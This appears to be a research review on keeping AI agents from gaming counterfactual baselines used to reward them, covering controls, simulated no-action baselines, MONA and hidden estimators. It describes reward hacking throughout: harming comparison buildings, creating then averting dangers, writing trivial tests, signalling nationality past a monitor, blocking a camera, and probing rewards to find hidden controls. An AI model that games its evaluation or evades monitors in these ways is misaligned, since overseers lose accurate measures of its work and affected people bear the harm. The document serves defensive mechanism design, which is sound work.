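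Using the controls' median instead of their mean makes the estimate noisier and sometimes biased. For normally distributed outcomes in a large group, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so the evaluator needs about 57% more controls for the same precision. When a few units have very high values, as with hospital bills, the median is lower than the mean, so comparing the treated units' mean with the controls' median biases the estimate. Using the median for both groups removes most of that bias but creates a worse problem, because the agent could then neglect almost half of the treated units without losing any reward.

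### Asking the agent for its own baseline

Electricity researchers have tried to reward honesty rather than make manipulation harder. In *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) let each household state its own baseline. The simpler version of their scheme has three steps.

1. Before an event, each household reports how much electricity it would use if nobody asked it to cut back.
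2. The operator picks households at random, each with probability p, and calls on them to reduce.
3. A household that gets the call receives a reward of r for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) by which it stays below its report. A household that does not get the call pays a penalty for every kWh by which it falls short of its report.

The penalty per kWh is at least the retail price, e. Suppose a household overstates its baseline by one kWh. If the call comes, it earns r for a reduction that never happened. If no call comes, it must either pay the penalty or buy a kWh it doesn't want, and the cheaper of these costs e. Its expected gain from the lie is

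p × r − (1 − p) × e,

which is zero or less as long as

p ≤ e/(r + e).

Understating the baseline doesn't help either. If the household is called, it gives up r for each kWh it left out, and if it isn't called, it gains nothing from the understatement, so it does best to report its true baseline.

In Muthirayan and colleagues' example, electricity costs 15 cents per kWh and the reward is $1.15 per kWh, so p can be at most 0.15/1.30, or 11.5%. If p is 10%, overstating by one kWh earns a household 11.5 cents on average and costs it 13.5 cents. If p is 20%, it earns 23 cents and costs 12 cents, and they prove that every household will then report the largest number it can.

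The low probability raises costs because the operator must sign up households with almost nine times the reduction it needs for any one event. The reward must also be high enough to persuade the most reluctant household. In the full version, households also report how much a kWh is worth to them, and the operator sets each household's reward from the other households' reports, much as a second-price auction sets the winner's price. This lowers the cost from $1.51 to $0.84 per kWh, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for schemes of this type.

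The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that each household knows exactly how much it would use, values every kWh up to that amount equally, and gets no value from any more. The full version adds the assumption that households do not know how the operator sorts them into groups.

Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, drop the first two of these assumptions and let use vary unpredictably. The truth is then no longer exactly optimal. With a penalty that grows with the square of the error, households overstate their average use by

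(h + s) × r × p/(1 − p),

where h measures how strongly a household responds to price and s is larger when the penalty is gentler. In one of their examples, with p = 0.1 and a reward of 5 cents, the overstatement is about a thousandth of a kWh. Without the penalty, households would report very high numbers. To keep p at 0.1, the operator must recruit ten groups and call one of them each time. It may also have to waive the penalty for small errors, so that honest households don't lose money by joining, and that allows some inflation back in.

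In an AI version, the cooling agent would announce each morning how much electricity the buildings would use under their ordinary controls. A random draw would then decide whether the agent or the ordinary controls ran the buildings that day. A household pays for the electricity it wastes to match a false report, but an agent loses nothing by wasting electricity unless its designer penalizes it. The agent must therefore have no influence over the buildings on days when the ordinary controls run them.

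If it has none, the retail price no longer limits the effective penalty, and the designer can let the agent work more often. Call the penalty v. An agent uncertain about the day's use will raise its report until the chance that actual use falls below it equals

p × r / [(1 − p) × v].

Setting v at twice p × r/(1 − p) makes this chance one half, so the agent reports the median of its forecast. If the agent is in charge on 90% of days, v must be 18 times r. An honest agent would then receive large penalties for ordinary forecasting errors on the remaining 10%, so its reward would be very noisy.

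### Letting an interested party choose the estimator

An agent that analyzes its own results can bias the estimate by choosing which covariates to adjust for. Hiding the outcomes until it has chosen does not fully prevent this. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) shows that an analyst who picks covariates without seeing outcomes can still produce a bias proportional to the one an analyst with full access could produce.

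Spiess (2025), in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, asks what a designer should allow such an analyst to do. The designer wants an estimate close to the true effect, τ. The analyst wants one close to some target of its own, τ*, perhaps a large number that will attract attention. Spiess's answer is to fix the estimator's bias in advance, for instance at zero, and leave the rest to the analyst. For any unbiased estimate τ̂, the analyst's expected squared distance from its target is

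E(τ̂ − τ*)² = E(τ̂ − τ)² + (τ − τ*)².

The analyst cannot change the last term, so it can get closer to its target only by reducing the first term, which is what the designer wants. Spiess proves that, for a suitable choice of the bias, no other restriction does better against the worst analyst of this kind.

Spiess (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with one worker who would earn $1,190 with job training and $1,080 without it, an effect of $110. A coin toss decides whether the worker gets the training. The estimate is double the observed earnings, with a minus sign if there was no training, so it is either $2,380 or −$2,160. These average to the correct $110, but the standard error is $2,270. If the analyst first subtracts from the earnings a guess of $1,100, based only on data about other workers, the two possible estimates become $180 and $40. They still average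 $110, and the standard error falls to $70. A dishonest guess of $500 would give $1,380 and −$1,160, which also average $110. The analyst can therefore use what they know to make the estimate more precise, but cannot shift its average by choosing a dishonest guess.

Spiess also proves that every estimator with a fixed bias takes this form, adjusting each unit with data from the others. The result assumes random assignment, no interference and covariates that the analyst cannot alter. Requiring a fixed bias therefore stops an agent from picking whichever formula gives the largest estimate, but it does not protect the control group from manipulation. An agent whose reward equals the estimate would also have no reason to pick a precise unbiased estimator, since all unbiased estimators give it the same average reward.

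### The designs compared

| Design | Stops harm to controls? | Stops timing? | Stops use of covariates? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment by the evaluator | No | Yes, if start and end dates are also out of the agent's hands | Yes, with plain averages | Controls go without help |
| Clusters and buffer zones | Only where effects stay inside the boundary | As for random assignment | As for random assignment | Noise |
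| Random on and off periods | Only if effects fade quickly | Yes | Yes, with plain averages | Days without the agent |
| Frozen forecast | Yes, but burdens can move to outsiders | Only with fixed dates | Only with outside data | Drift |
| Physical limit | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator sets the tasks | Yes, if the evaluator sets the tasks | Rarely available, does not measure impact |
| Reference run by the evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Computing time, works only for repeatable tasks |
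| Baseline from a separate builder | Yes, if the agent cannot reach it | Not by itself | Only with data from outside the agent | Uneven quality |
| Reward for the total outcome | Yes, if it includes everyone affected | Yes, over a fixed period | Yes, if the agent supplies no data | Much more noise |
| Median or trimmed mean | Only for damage to a few | No | No | Noise, bias in skewed data |
| Self-reported baseline | Yes, if waste in off periods costs the agent or is impossible | Yes | Yes | Many idle participants or large penalties |
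| Estimator with fixed bias | No | Only through random assignment | Stops the choice of formula, not altered records | Needs a randomized experiment |

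## Can a simulated baseline replace the comparison group?

A *no-action baseline* comes from a model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In the cooling example, the evaluator would simulate the plant and its buildings under the ordinary controls, then subtract the AI-managed buildings' actual energy use from the simulated figure. Because the baseline is simulated, the agent gains nothing by wasting energy in a comparison building. As with a frozen forecast, it can still gain by moving a burden to someone outside the measured group. The evaluator can start the simulation from any moment, including one after the agent has already changed conditions, and the agent's incentives depend heavily on that choice.

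### Where the simulation starts

Research on this choice began with a different problem, which was how to stop agents from causing *side effects*, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without listing every possible accident. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

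reward = r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Let s₀ be the starting state, sₜ the state after t steps, and I(s) the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. They compared three baselines:

| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
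|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as the agent found it |
| Inaction from the start | s′ₜ = I(I(…I(s₀))), with I applied t times | The world now if the agent had never acted |
| Inaction from the previous step | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world now if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines with a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent heads for a goal square. The agent can reach the goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three kinds of distance measure led the agent to remove the sushi, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. The researchers call this "interference", meaning that the agent prevents a change it did not cause, not that it affects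 a control. The agent did not interfere under either inaction baseline, because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

In another world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to the edge and break it. If the baseline assumes the agent did nothing from the start, it contains a broken vase, so the agent incurs a penalty at every later step because the real vase is whole. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*, or undoing a good result to return to the baseline. A baseline that assumes inaction only from the previous step prevented offsetting in all eight versions, because once the agent has rescued the vase, the next baseline contains a whole vase.

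### Rewarding impact instead of penalizing it

These penalties discourage an agent from changing the world, whereas a reward for estimated impact encourages it. A designer cannot convert one into the other by replacing the minus sign with a plus. One of the distance measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so a plus sign would pay the agent for closing off options. The designer needs a measure V of how good a state is, and can then give

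credit = V(s) − V(s′).

Suppose a whole vase is worth 10 and a broken one 0. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent earns 10 − 10 = 0 for saving the vase. This before-and-after comparison leaves out the fact that the vase was about to break.

With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent gets 10 − 0 = 10 points for saving the vase and loses them if it puts the vase back on the belt, so it no longer has a reason to offset. This baseline also meets the condition for a safe difference reward, because nothing the agent does can alter it.

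The baseline of inaction from the previous step performed best in a penalty, but it fails badly in a reward. The agent can wait until the vase is about to fall and lift it off the belt for 10 points. It can then put the vase back, which loses no points because the vase is still whole, and rescue it again for another 10. The agent also returned the vase to the belt under the penalty, but it did so to undo the rescue rather than to repeat it.

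### Creating a danger and then averting it

The cooling agent could do the same thing in two steps. On day 1 it programs a pump to stop the next morning, which changes nothing that day. On day 2 it cancels the instruction before the pump stops. If the pump had stopped, each treated building would have used 120 units instead of 100.

| Energy use per building | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
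| What happened | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| If the agent had done nothing from the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| If the agent had done nothing on that day | 100 | 120 | 220 |

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent earns 200 − 200 = 0, which is its true impact. If the baseline is inaction from the previous step, it earns 220 − 200 = 20 units per building for averting a danger it created. Better valve settings would have earned 6 on each of the two days, or 12 in total.

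The simulated firefighting agents had a reward of this kind because the simulator reran one step at a time. In principle, an agent could have earned more by letting a small fire spread before fighting it.

Krakovna and colleagues recognized that a one-step comparison misses delayed harm, such as that of putting a vase on the belt. Their remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the simulator runs forward with the agent idle, once from the state after the latest action and once from the baseline state. Applied to a reward, this closes the loophole. Let Wₖ be total energy use over the whole period if the agent takes its first k actions and then does nothing. The credit for action k is

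Wₖ₋₁ − Wₖ.

In the pump example, W₀ = 200, W₁ = 220 and W₂ = 200, so the agent loses 20 on day 1 and earns 20 on day 2. For any number of actions n, the intermediate terms cancel and the total credit is W₀ − Wₙ, the same as with a baseline of inaction from the start.

Whether the penalty for creating a danger offsets the credit for removing it depends on details that a designer could easily get wrong. If the rollout covers seven days and the agent programs the pump to stop in ten, the agent gets no penalty for programming the stop but still earns 20 for canceling it later. The agent also keeps the 20 if the designer never lets a day's credit fall below zero, because creating the danger then can't reduce its total. A baseline of inaction from the start has a similar weakness if the evaluator resets the starting point, say at each yearly review. A danger that the agent created in December then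 becomes part of the January baseline, and the agent earns credit for removing it.

### What counts as doing nothing

Inaction can be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. An agent penalized for its impact relative to such a baseline becomes careless. Krakovna and colleagues note that it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car crashes in the baseline anyway.

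When used to calculate a reward, the same baseline overstates the good the agent does. If a crash carries a 100-point penalty and a winding road has 60 bends, a baseline of inaction from the previous step includes a crash at every bend, so the agent gets 6,000 points for one uneventful trip. Inaction from the start is no better if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

The evaluator therefore has to replace "nothing" with a sensible default policy. This is easy for the cooling agent, because the ordinary controls exist and engineers know how they behave. But an agent that has run a new hospital ward since the day it opened has no predecessor, so someone would have to invent a routine to judge it against.

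### Scoring the agent as if the controls were untouched

An evaluator who wants to keep real controls can simulate only the part of their outcomes that the agent might corrupt. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. The method scores each action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under a default action. The agent's decision then can't affect the reward through that variable, which removes the agent's instrumental control incentive over it.

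In the cooling example the delicate variable is the controls' energy use, C. Let a be what the agent does and ā the default, which is to leave the plant to its ordinary controls. The reward becomes

C(ā) − T(a).

Wasting energy in the controls now earns 100 − 100 = 0 instead of 7, while better valve settings still earn 6. On a hot day C(ā) rises to 110, so the reward still corrects for weather, which is the reason the evaluator wanted controls. Shifting load to the controls earns 100 − 95 = 5 instead of 10, which is less than the 6 for better valve settings but still a positive reward.

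Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where a person blocks the short path to an ice-cream cone. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and collected a reward of 10. A second agent, which was scored as if the person had stayed on the path, took the long way round for a reward of 1. When the researchers made this second agent's actions random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. An agent that accidentally raised the controls' use might benefit in the same way if the evaluator computed the default from that moment on.

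The method needs a causal model of the plant that specifies how the agent's settings reach each building and what the controls would have used under the default, given the same weather. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate that natural value:

- simulate a trusted default policy;
- use a rule for how the variable usually changes;
- hold the variable at its initial value.

Holding the controls' use at 100 would be simplest, but it would lose the weather correction. With any method, the estimate must not use anything the agent's action has affected, including the controls' actual meter readings.

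Experiments cannot fully replace the model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when effects last beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify such a score without further assumptions. In the cooling plant, the control buildings' energy use might warm the water that returns to the plant and so change the treated buildings' energy use the next day. The score then requires knowing how much energy the treated buildings would use under the agent's settings if the control buildings behaved as if the agent had done nothing, and those two conditions never occur together on a real day.

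Removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect also does not guarantee that the effect disappears. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles and removed its incentive to change users' preferences. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they were shown. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to harm the comparison buildings might still leave them short of cold water while supplying its own.

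### Stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps

Programming the pump to stop earns nothing on day 1. An agent learns to do it only because ordinary reinforcement learning passes part of the day 2 reward back to the action that made it possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favors the action with the highest

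immediate reward + expected later rewards,

whereas MONA favors the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. In the pump example, the day 1 instruction is worth 0 + 20 = 20 under ordinary training. Under MONA, it is worth 0 plus the approval of an overseer who sees no reason to stop a working pump. MONA would also remove a home battery's incentive to raise ordinary evening use to earn later payments.

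Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer, and to exploit anything that raises its reward within one step. MONA would therefore not stop a cooling agent from shifting load to its comparison group if the shift and the reward came on the same day.

The first MONA experiment resembles a case where an agent sets its own standard of comparison. A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which the researchers graded with the model's own tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a better, hidden set. With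 MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained the ordinary way still reached a nearly perfect score by signaling nationality indirectly in the summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

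A third experiment used a grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training led to this behavior in 91.5% of runs, while MONA led to it in none.

Cheating can return if the evaluator runs a simulator forward and uses the simulated result as approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and treated the outcome as approval for the summary. The cheating returned because the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it. In the cooling plant, a simulation of the agent's usual behavior would include the cancellation on day 2, so the day 1 instruction would receive an approval score of 20.

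Human forecasts can fail in the same way. In *43*, a podcast interview with the MONA researcher David Lindner, Filan (2025) describes a dangerous middle ground in which the overseer foresees that a plan will score well but doesn't realize that it will do so for a bad reason. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, since some traders might spot the trick and bet on the high score without explaining it.

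MONA can also make an agent perform worse. Cleaning a chiller takes energy today and saves more over the following months, but a MONA agent learns to do it only if the overseer's approval reflects those savings. The agent also can't learn good strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems that existed then, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

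Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent optimize over several steps instead of one. Lindner recalled in the interview that, in the camera world, the agent still behaved well with horizons of roughly five to 15 steps when the approval contained random errors, but started cheating again with longer horizons. He expected systematic errors to be a bigger problem than random ones.

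Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in the camera world with one that a simple model had learned from examples. His best version produced no cheating, but the agent did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most were not repeated. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result does not yet show that learned approval is safe.

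### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a simulated baseline is only as accurate as its model. A model that overpredicts energy use inflates the agent's reward. But the agent cannot change that error if the baseline simulates inaction from the start, for a fixed set of buildings over a fixed period, so even a poor model does not distort its incentives. The agent can exploit the error only if it influences where the model is applied, either by choosing which buildings and days count or by shaping the state from which the simulation starts.

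Suppose the cooling agent can run the plant in any of 20 conditions, such as different water temperatures, and each day's simulation starts from the plant's current condition. The model's errors average zero across the conditions, with a standard deviation of 4 units. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The agent can therefore add about 7.5 units to its estimated impact by moving the plant into the condition where the error favors it most, which is more than the 6 units it gains from better valve settings.

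Testing the model's average accuracy would not reveal this problem. The hotel model that predicted total energy use to within 0.07% could still have predicted far too much on particular days, and an agent that could choose among days would favor those. The danger is greater if the agent supplies the model, because an agent rewarded for impact would gain by predicting that everything would go badly without it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of side-effect penalties, explicitly assumes that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world.

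In a building, the evaluator can check the model by handing control back to the ordinary system on random days, including days when the plant is in an unusual condition. This is rarely possible for social outcomes that take years to appear. Suppose an AI agent runs job training in 30 towns and its reward depends on employment five years later. To check the predicted employment without the program, the evaluator has to find similar towns without it and wait five years. Those towns are a comparison group, so if the evaluator uses them to correct the model, and the corrected model sets the agent's later rewards, the agent again has a reason to want them to do badly.

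Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic environments, where small disturbances can have large effects, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction, whether or not the action was good. The wildfire simulator could cancel out luck by replaying the same random events, but nobody can replay five years in a town. An evaluator can average a thousand simulated futures to steady the baseline, but still has only one real outcome to compare with it.

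Suppose chance moves each town's employment rate by about 3 percentage points and the training really adds 1 point. If the chance movements are independent across towns, averaging over all 30 towns reduces the chance error to 3/√30, or about 0.55 points, so the effect is barely detectable. But if the model underestimates every town's employment rate without the training by 1 point, the training appears to add 2 points, and including more towns would not correct the error.

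## Can the estimator stay hidden from the agent?

A designer could add secrecy to the protections described earlier by hiding the list of controls, the formula that turns data into a baseline, or even the existence of a comparison. Without the list, an agent cannot single out the comparison buildings for harm, and without the formula, it cannot tell which records are worth altering. But all of these affect the reward, so an agent that keeps receiving rewards may gradually work them out.

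### What hiding the controls achieves

Suppose the evaluator secretly draws n controls at random from N candidates, and the agent adds d units to the energy use of one candidate. That building has an n/N chance of being a control, in which case the controls' average rises by d/n. The expected rise in the estimated impact is

(n/N) × (d/n) = d/N.

If 50 controls are hidden among 500 candidate buildings, doing 10 units of damage to one candidate raises the expected estimate by 0.02, compared with 0.2 if the agent knows that the building is a control. The agent still gains from damaging a random candidate, so whether hiding the controls deters it depends on how much reward it loses by doing damage. If each unit of damage reduces its reward by 0.01, damaging a known control is worthwhile because it gains 0.02 per unit, but damaging a random candidate is not, because the expected gain is only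 0.002 per unit.

Secrecy also reduces the reward for shifting load. In the cooling example, the agent moved 5 units from each of 50 treated buildings onto the controls, 250 units in all, and earned 10. If it has to spread those 250 units over 500 candidate buildings, each building's use rises by only 0.5 and the agent earns 5.5. Improving the valve settings, which earns 6, is then the better choice, although an agent that can do both still gains by also shifting load.

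Hiding which buildings are the controls doesn't stop an agent from inflating the estimate by harming every candidate. If the agent adds 5 units to all 500 buildings, the estimate rises by 5 whichever ones the evaluator drew as controls. An agent that knew the 50 controls could get the same result by wasting 250 units instead of 2,500. When a shared plant makes it as easy to harm 500 buildings as 50, secrecy can therefore increase the damage tenfold. With the earlier cost function of 0.005d² per building, spreading the harm over all 500 candidates cuts the inflation of the estimate from 2 to 0.2, but the total damage remains 100 units.

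The simulated home battery in Honolulu still raised the household's electricity use on ordinary evenings, even though it had no information about which ones would count toward a baseline.

### How an agent can find the controls

Suppose the reward is a fixed weighted sum of the candidates' energy use minus the treated buildings' average, with no noise. If the agent raises one candidate's use by d, its reward rises by w × d, where w is that building's weight, so dividing the rise by d gives w. Each independent trial supplies one equation, so 500 trials reveal all 500 weights. The same method reveals the weights on covariates in a linear formula, such as the 5 units per degree of outdoor temperature.

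Noise slows this down. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each reward, and assume that the agent already knows its usual average reward. After k trials with the change, its average reward has a standard error of s/√k. The change stands out by two standard errors when

k = 4s²/(wd)².

With 50 treated buildings and 50 equally weighted controls, s was about 1 unit a day and each control's weight w is 1/50. Adding 5 units to one control changes the reward by 0.1, which the agent needs about 400 days to detect. Adding 50 units changes the reward by 1, which takes about 4 days to detect, so an agent that avoids large, visible damage will also find it harder to discover the estimator.

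The agent can test all 500 candidate buildings together by adding 5 units to a different random half of them each day. For each building, it then compares the average reward on days when it added units there with the average on other days. By the same two-standard-error rule, this takes about 1,800 days, or five years, while testing the buildings one at a time, at 400 days each, would take centuries.

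A monthly reward gives the agent fewer separate tests than a daily one. If the agent has to keep each random half in place for a month, the same comparison takes about 21 years, even though a monthly average is less noisy than a daily reward. If the reward depends on employment five years later, one agent working in one place will learn almost nothing about the controls.

Copies of an agent remove much of this protection if they share their results. A thousand copies that face the same hidden list could finish the five-year test in about two days. The designer could give each copy its own list, so that what one copy learned would not help the others.

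Designers could also add noise deliberately. This would hinder the search for individual controls much more than it would hinder honest learning, because a saving of 6 units is sixty times the 0.1 gained by damaging one control. If s rises from 1 to 10, the agent needs about 11 days to detect the saving and 40,000 to detect the control. But it would need only about 16 days to discover that adding 5 units to every candidate increases the estimated impact.

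### What research on reused test sets adds

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem. Contestants predict labels that the organizer keeps hidden, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission scored. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant can exploit these scores without learning anything about the task:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
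3. For each label, submit the answer that most of those lists gave.

Each list that the contestant keeps matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists scored on 4,000 labels would produce a final list that gets about 61% of those labels right. It would still get only 50% of any other labels right.

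Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.02, a contestant can see at most about 50 improvements, no matter how many lists they submit. The possible error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root of the number of submissions, as on an ordinary leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

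*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that a more aggressive attack still defeats the Ladder when the test set is small, and proposed releasing a score computed from a random resample of the data. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) showed that a randomized version of the Ladder has a smaller worst-case error than the original.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and test each change on the same data. Its method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether it has accepted a change and, if so, which one. The agent can then learn about the test data only through the history of these decisions, so the researchers can count every possible history and require enough evidence to cover them all. Suppose the agent proposes 8 changes per round and REUSE has accepted two in the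 first nine rounds. There are 36 ways to choose the two rounds and 8 × 8 ways to choose the changes, which makes 2,304 possible histories. With an overall error limit of 5%, a change in the tenth round must pass a test with an error allowance of about two in a billion.

Sun and colleagues tried this on an agent that improved a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds and reused 2,000 test examples. Under one common way of choosing changes, 20.7% of the accepted changes had not really improved the program. REUSE accepted no false improvements in 30 runs, and its final programs were almost exactly as good as those from the best rival method. A simpler correction for the number of tests also avoided false improvements, but it was so strict that the programs improved only a third as much.

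Feedback this sparse would hide most of the list of controls from the cooling agent. A run with three accepted changes in 200 rounds has about 670 million possible histories, or 29 bits of information, while identifying 50 controls among 500 candidates takes about 230 bits. But finding a single control takes only about 3 bits, so the agent might still learn enough to attack one or two buildings.

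These methods also assume that the agent cannot alter the test data, but an agent alters that data when it harms its controls. Limiting feedback slows the agent's search for the controls but does not distinguish harming them from helping the treated group.

### When secrecy makes the evaluator worse off

Research on *strategic classification* examines people who change their records to get a favorable decision. The usual example is a bank that approves loans by formula. A careful bank expects applicants to improve their records a little, for instance by closing a credit card, so it sets a higher threshold for approval.

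Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens if the bank sets that higher bar but keeps it secret. Applicants then guess the rule from decisions about people they know. The *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guesses, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive, so that secrecy hurts the bank, whenever

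share of applicants whose result changes > 2 × the bank's error rate with an open rule.

Secrecy can correct a decision only if the bank would have made a mistake under the open rule. Suppose the bank would be wrong about 3% of applicants under the open rule, and secrecy changes the decision for 10%. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 4 points.

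Every applicant whose result changes under the secret rule loses a loan they would have received under the open one. In simulations with data from an American lending site, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the bank rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under the open rule. One simulated applicant would have qualified with her true record, but she changed it because she guessed the rule wrong, and lost the loan.

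Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when decisions repeat. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with an open rule, or ten times as many when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of records that people could alter to match a single record. These results cover decision-makers who choose each rule without randomness.

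A cooling agent differs from a loan applicant because better valve settings are rewarded whether or not the agent knows the list of controls, so hiding the list does little to discourage honest effort. Hiding the goal could do much more harm. An agent that doesn't know whether room temperature counts might let the rooms get hot, or waste energy keeping them cooler than anyone wants.

This suggests revealing some things about the estimator and hiding others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure. In an invented example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point of credit score costs 0.05. Qualified applicants start at 65 and unqualified ones at 55. The bank's cutoff is 70, but applicants initially think it is equally likely to be 70, 85, 90, 95 or 100.

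| What the bank reveals | Qualified applicants | Unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 70 | Pay 0.25 and pass | Pay 0.75 and pass |
| The cutoff is 70 or 85 | Pay 0.25 for what they see as a 50% chance, and pass | Would have to pay 0.75 for a 50% chance, so do not try |
| Nothing | Would have to pay 0.25 for a 20% chance, so do not try | Do not try |

Only the partial hint separates the two groups at this cutoff. The bank could get the same result here by openly raising the cutoff to 76, but Cohen and colleagues show that a partial hint sometimes does better than the best open rule. They also prove that finding the best hint can be computationally intractable.

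Economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer make a separate case for deliberate vagueness in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the worker knows the pay formula, they may concentrate on the easier task even though the employer needs both. A worker who doesn't know which task will count for more can limit the risk by working on both. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that vagueness sometimes beats every open formula in their comparison, but the worker bears more risk.

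The argument depends on the worker disliking risk, but an AI agent trained to maximize its average reward has no reason to dislike it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two tasks earns a reward of 2 per unit of effort, while the other earns nothing. The agent expects 1 per unit from either task, so it puts all its effort into the easier one. The d/N result follows from the same reasoning, since the agent values a one-in-ten chance of harming a control at exactly a tenth of the value of certainly harming one. A designer could imitate the worker's caution by calculating several estimates from separate groups of controls and rewarding only the lowest. The agent would then gain little from harming one group, but chance errors would usually make the lowest estimate understate the impact of honest work.

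### Drawing the controls after the agent has acted

If the list of controls is fixed, the agent has time to discover it. The evaluator can instead draw a fresh set of 50 controls at random from the 500 candidates after each day ends. The agent then cannot use past rewards to predict which buildings will be drawn next. As long as it cannot predict or influence the random numbers, even years of trials or a thousand cooperating copies would not raise its expected return from harming one building above d/N.

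An evaluator can do the same with other parts of the estimator. For example, the evaluator could wait until a season ends and then randomly choose which days count, so that the agent could not save its best work for those days. This would not help against strategies that raise the estimate under every possible draw, such as harming all the candidates at once.

A fresh draw requires records for every building that the evaluator might select. If all 500 have meters, the evaluator could average all of them. Damage d to one building would then raise the estimate by d/N, the same as the expected gain under the secret draw. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, the protection therefore comes from the number of candidates, and secrecy adds nothing. Averaging all 500 would also make the estimate more precise, with a standard error of about 0.74 units a day instead of 1.0. A random draw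 is more useful when each measurement is expensive, as with a household survey or a medical examination, because the evaluator can measure 50 units and still give the agent the same incentives as a comparison group of 500 would.

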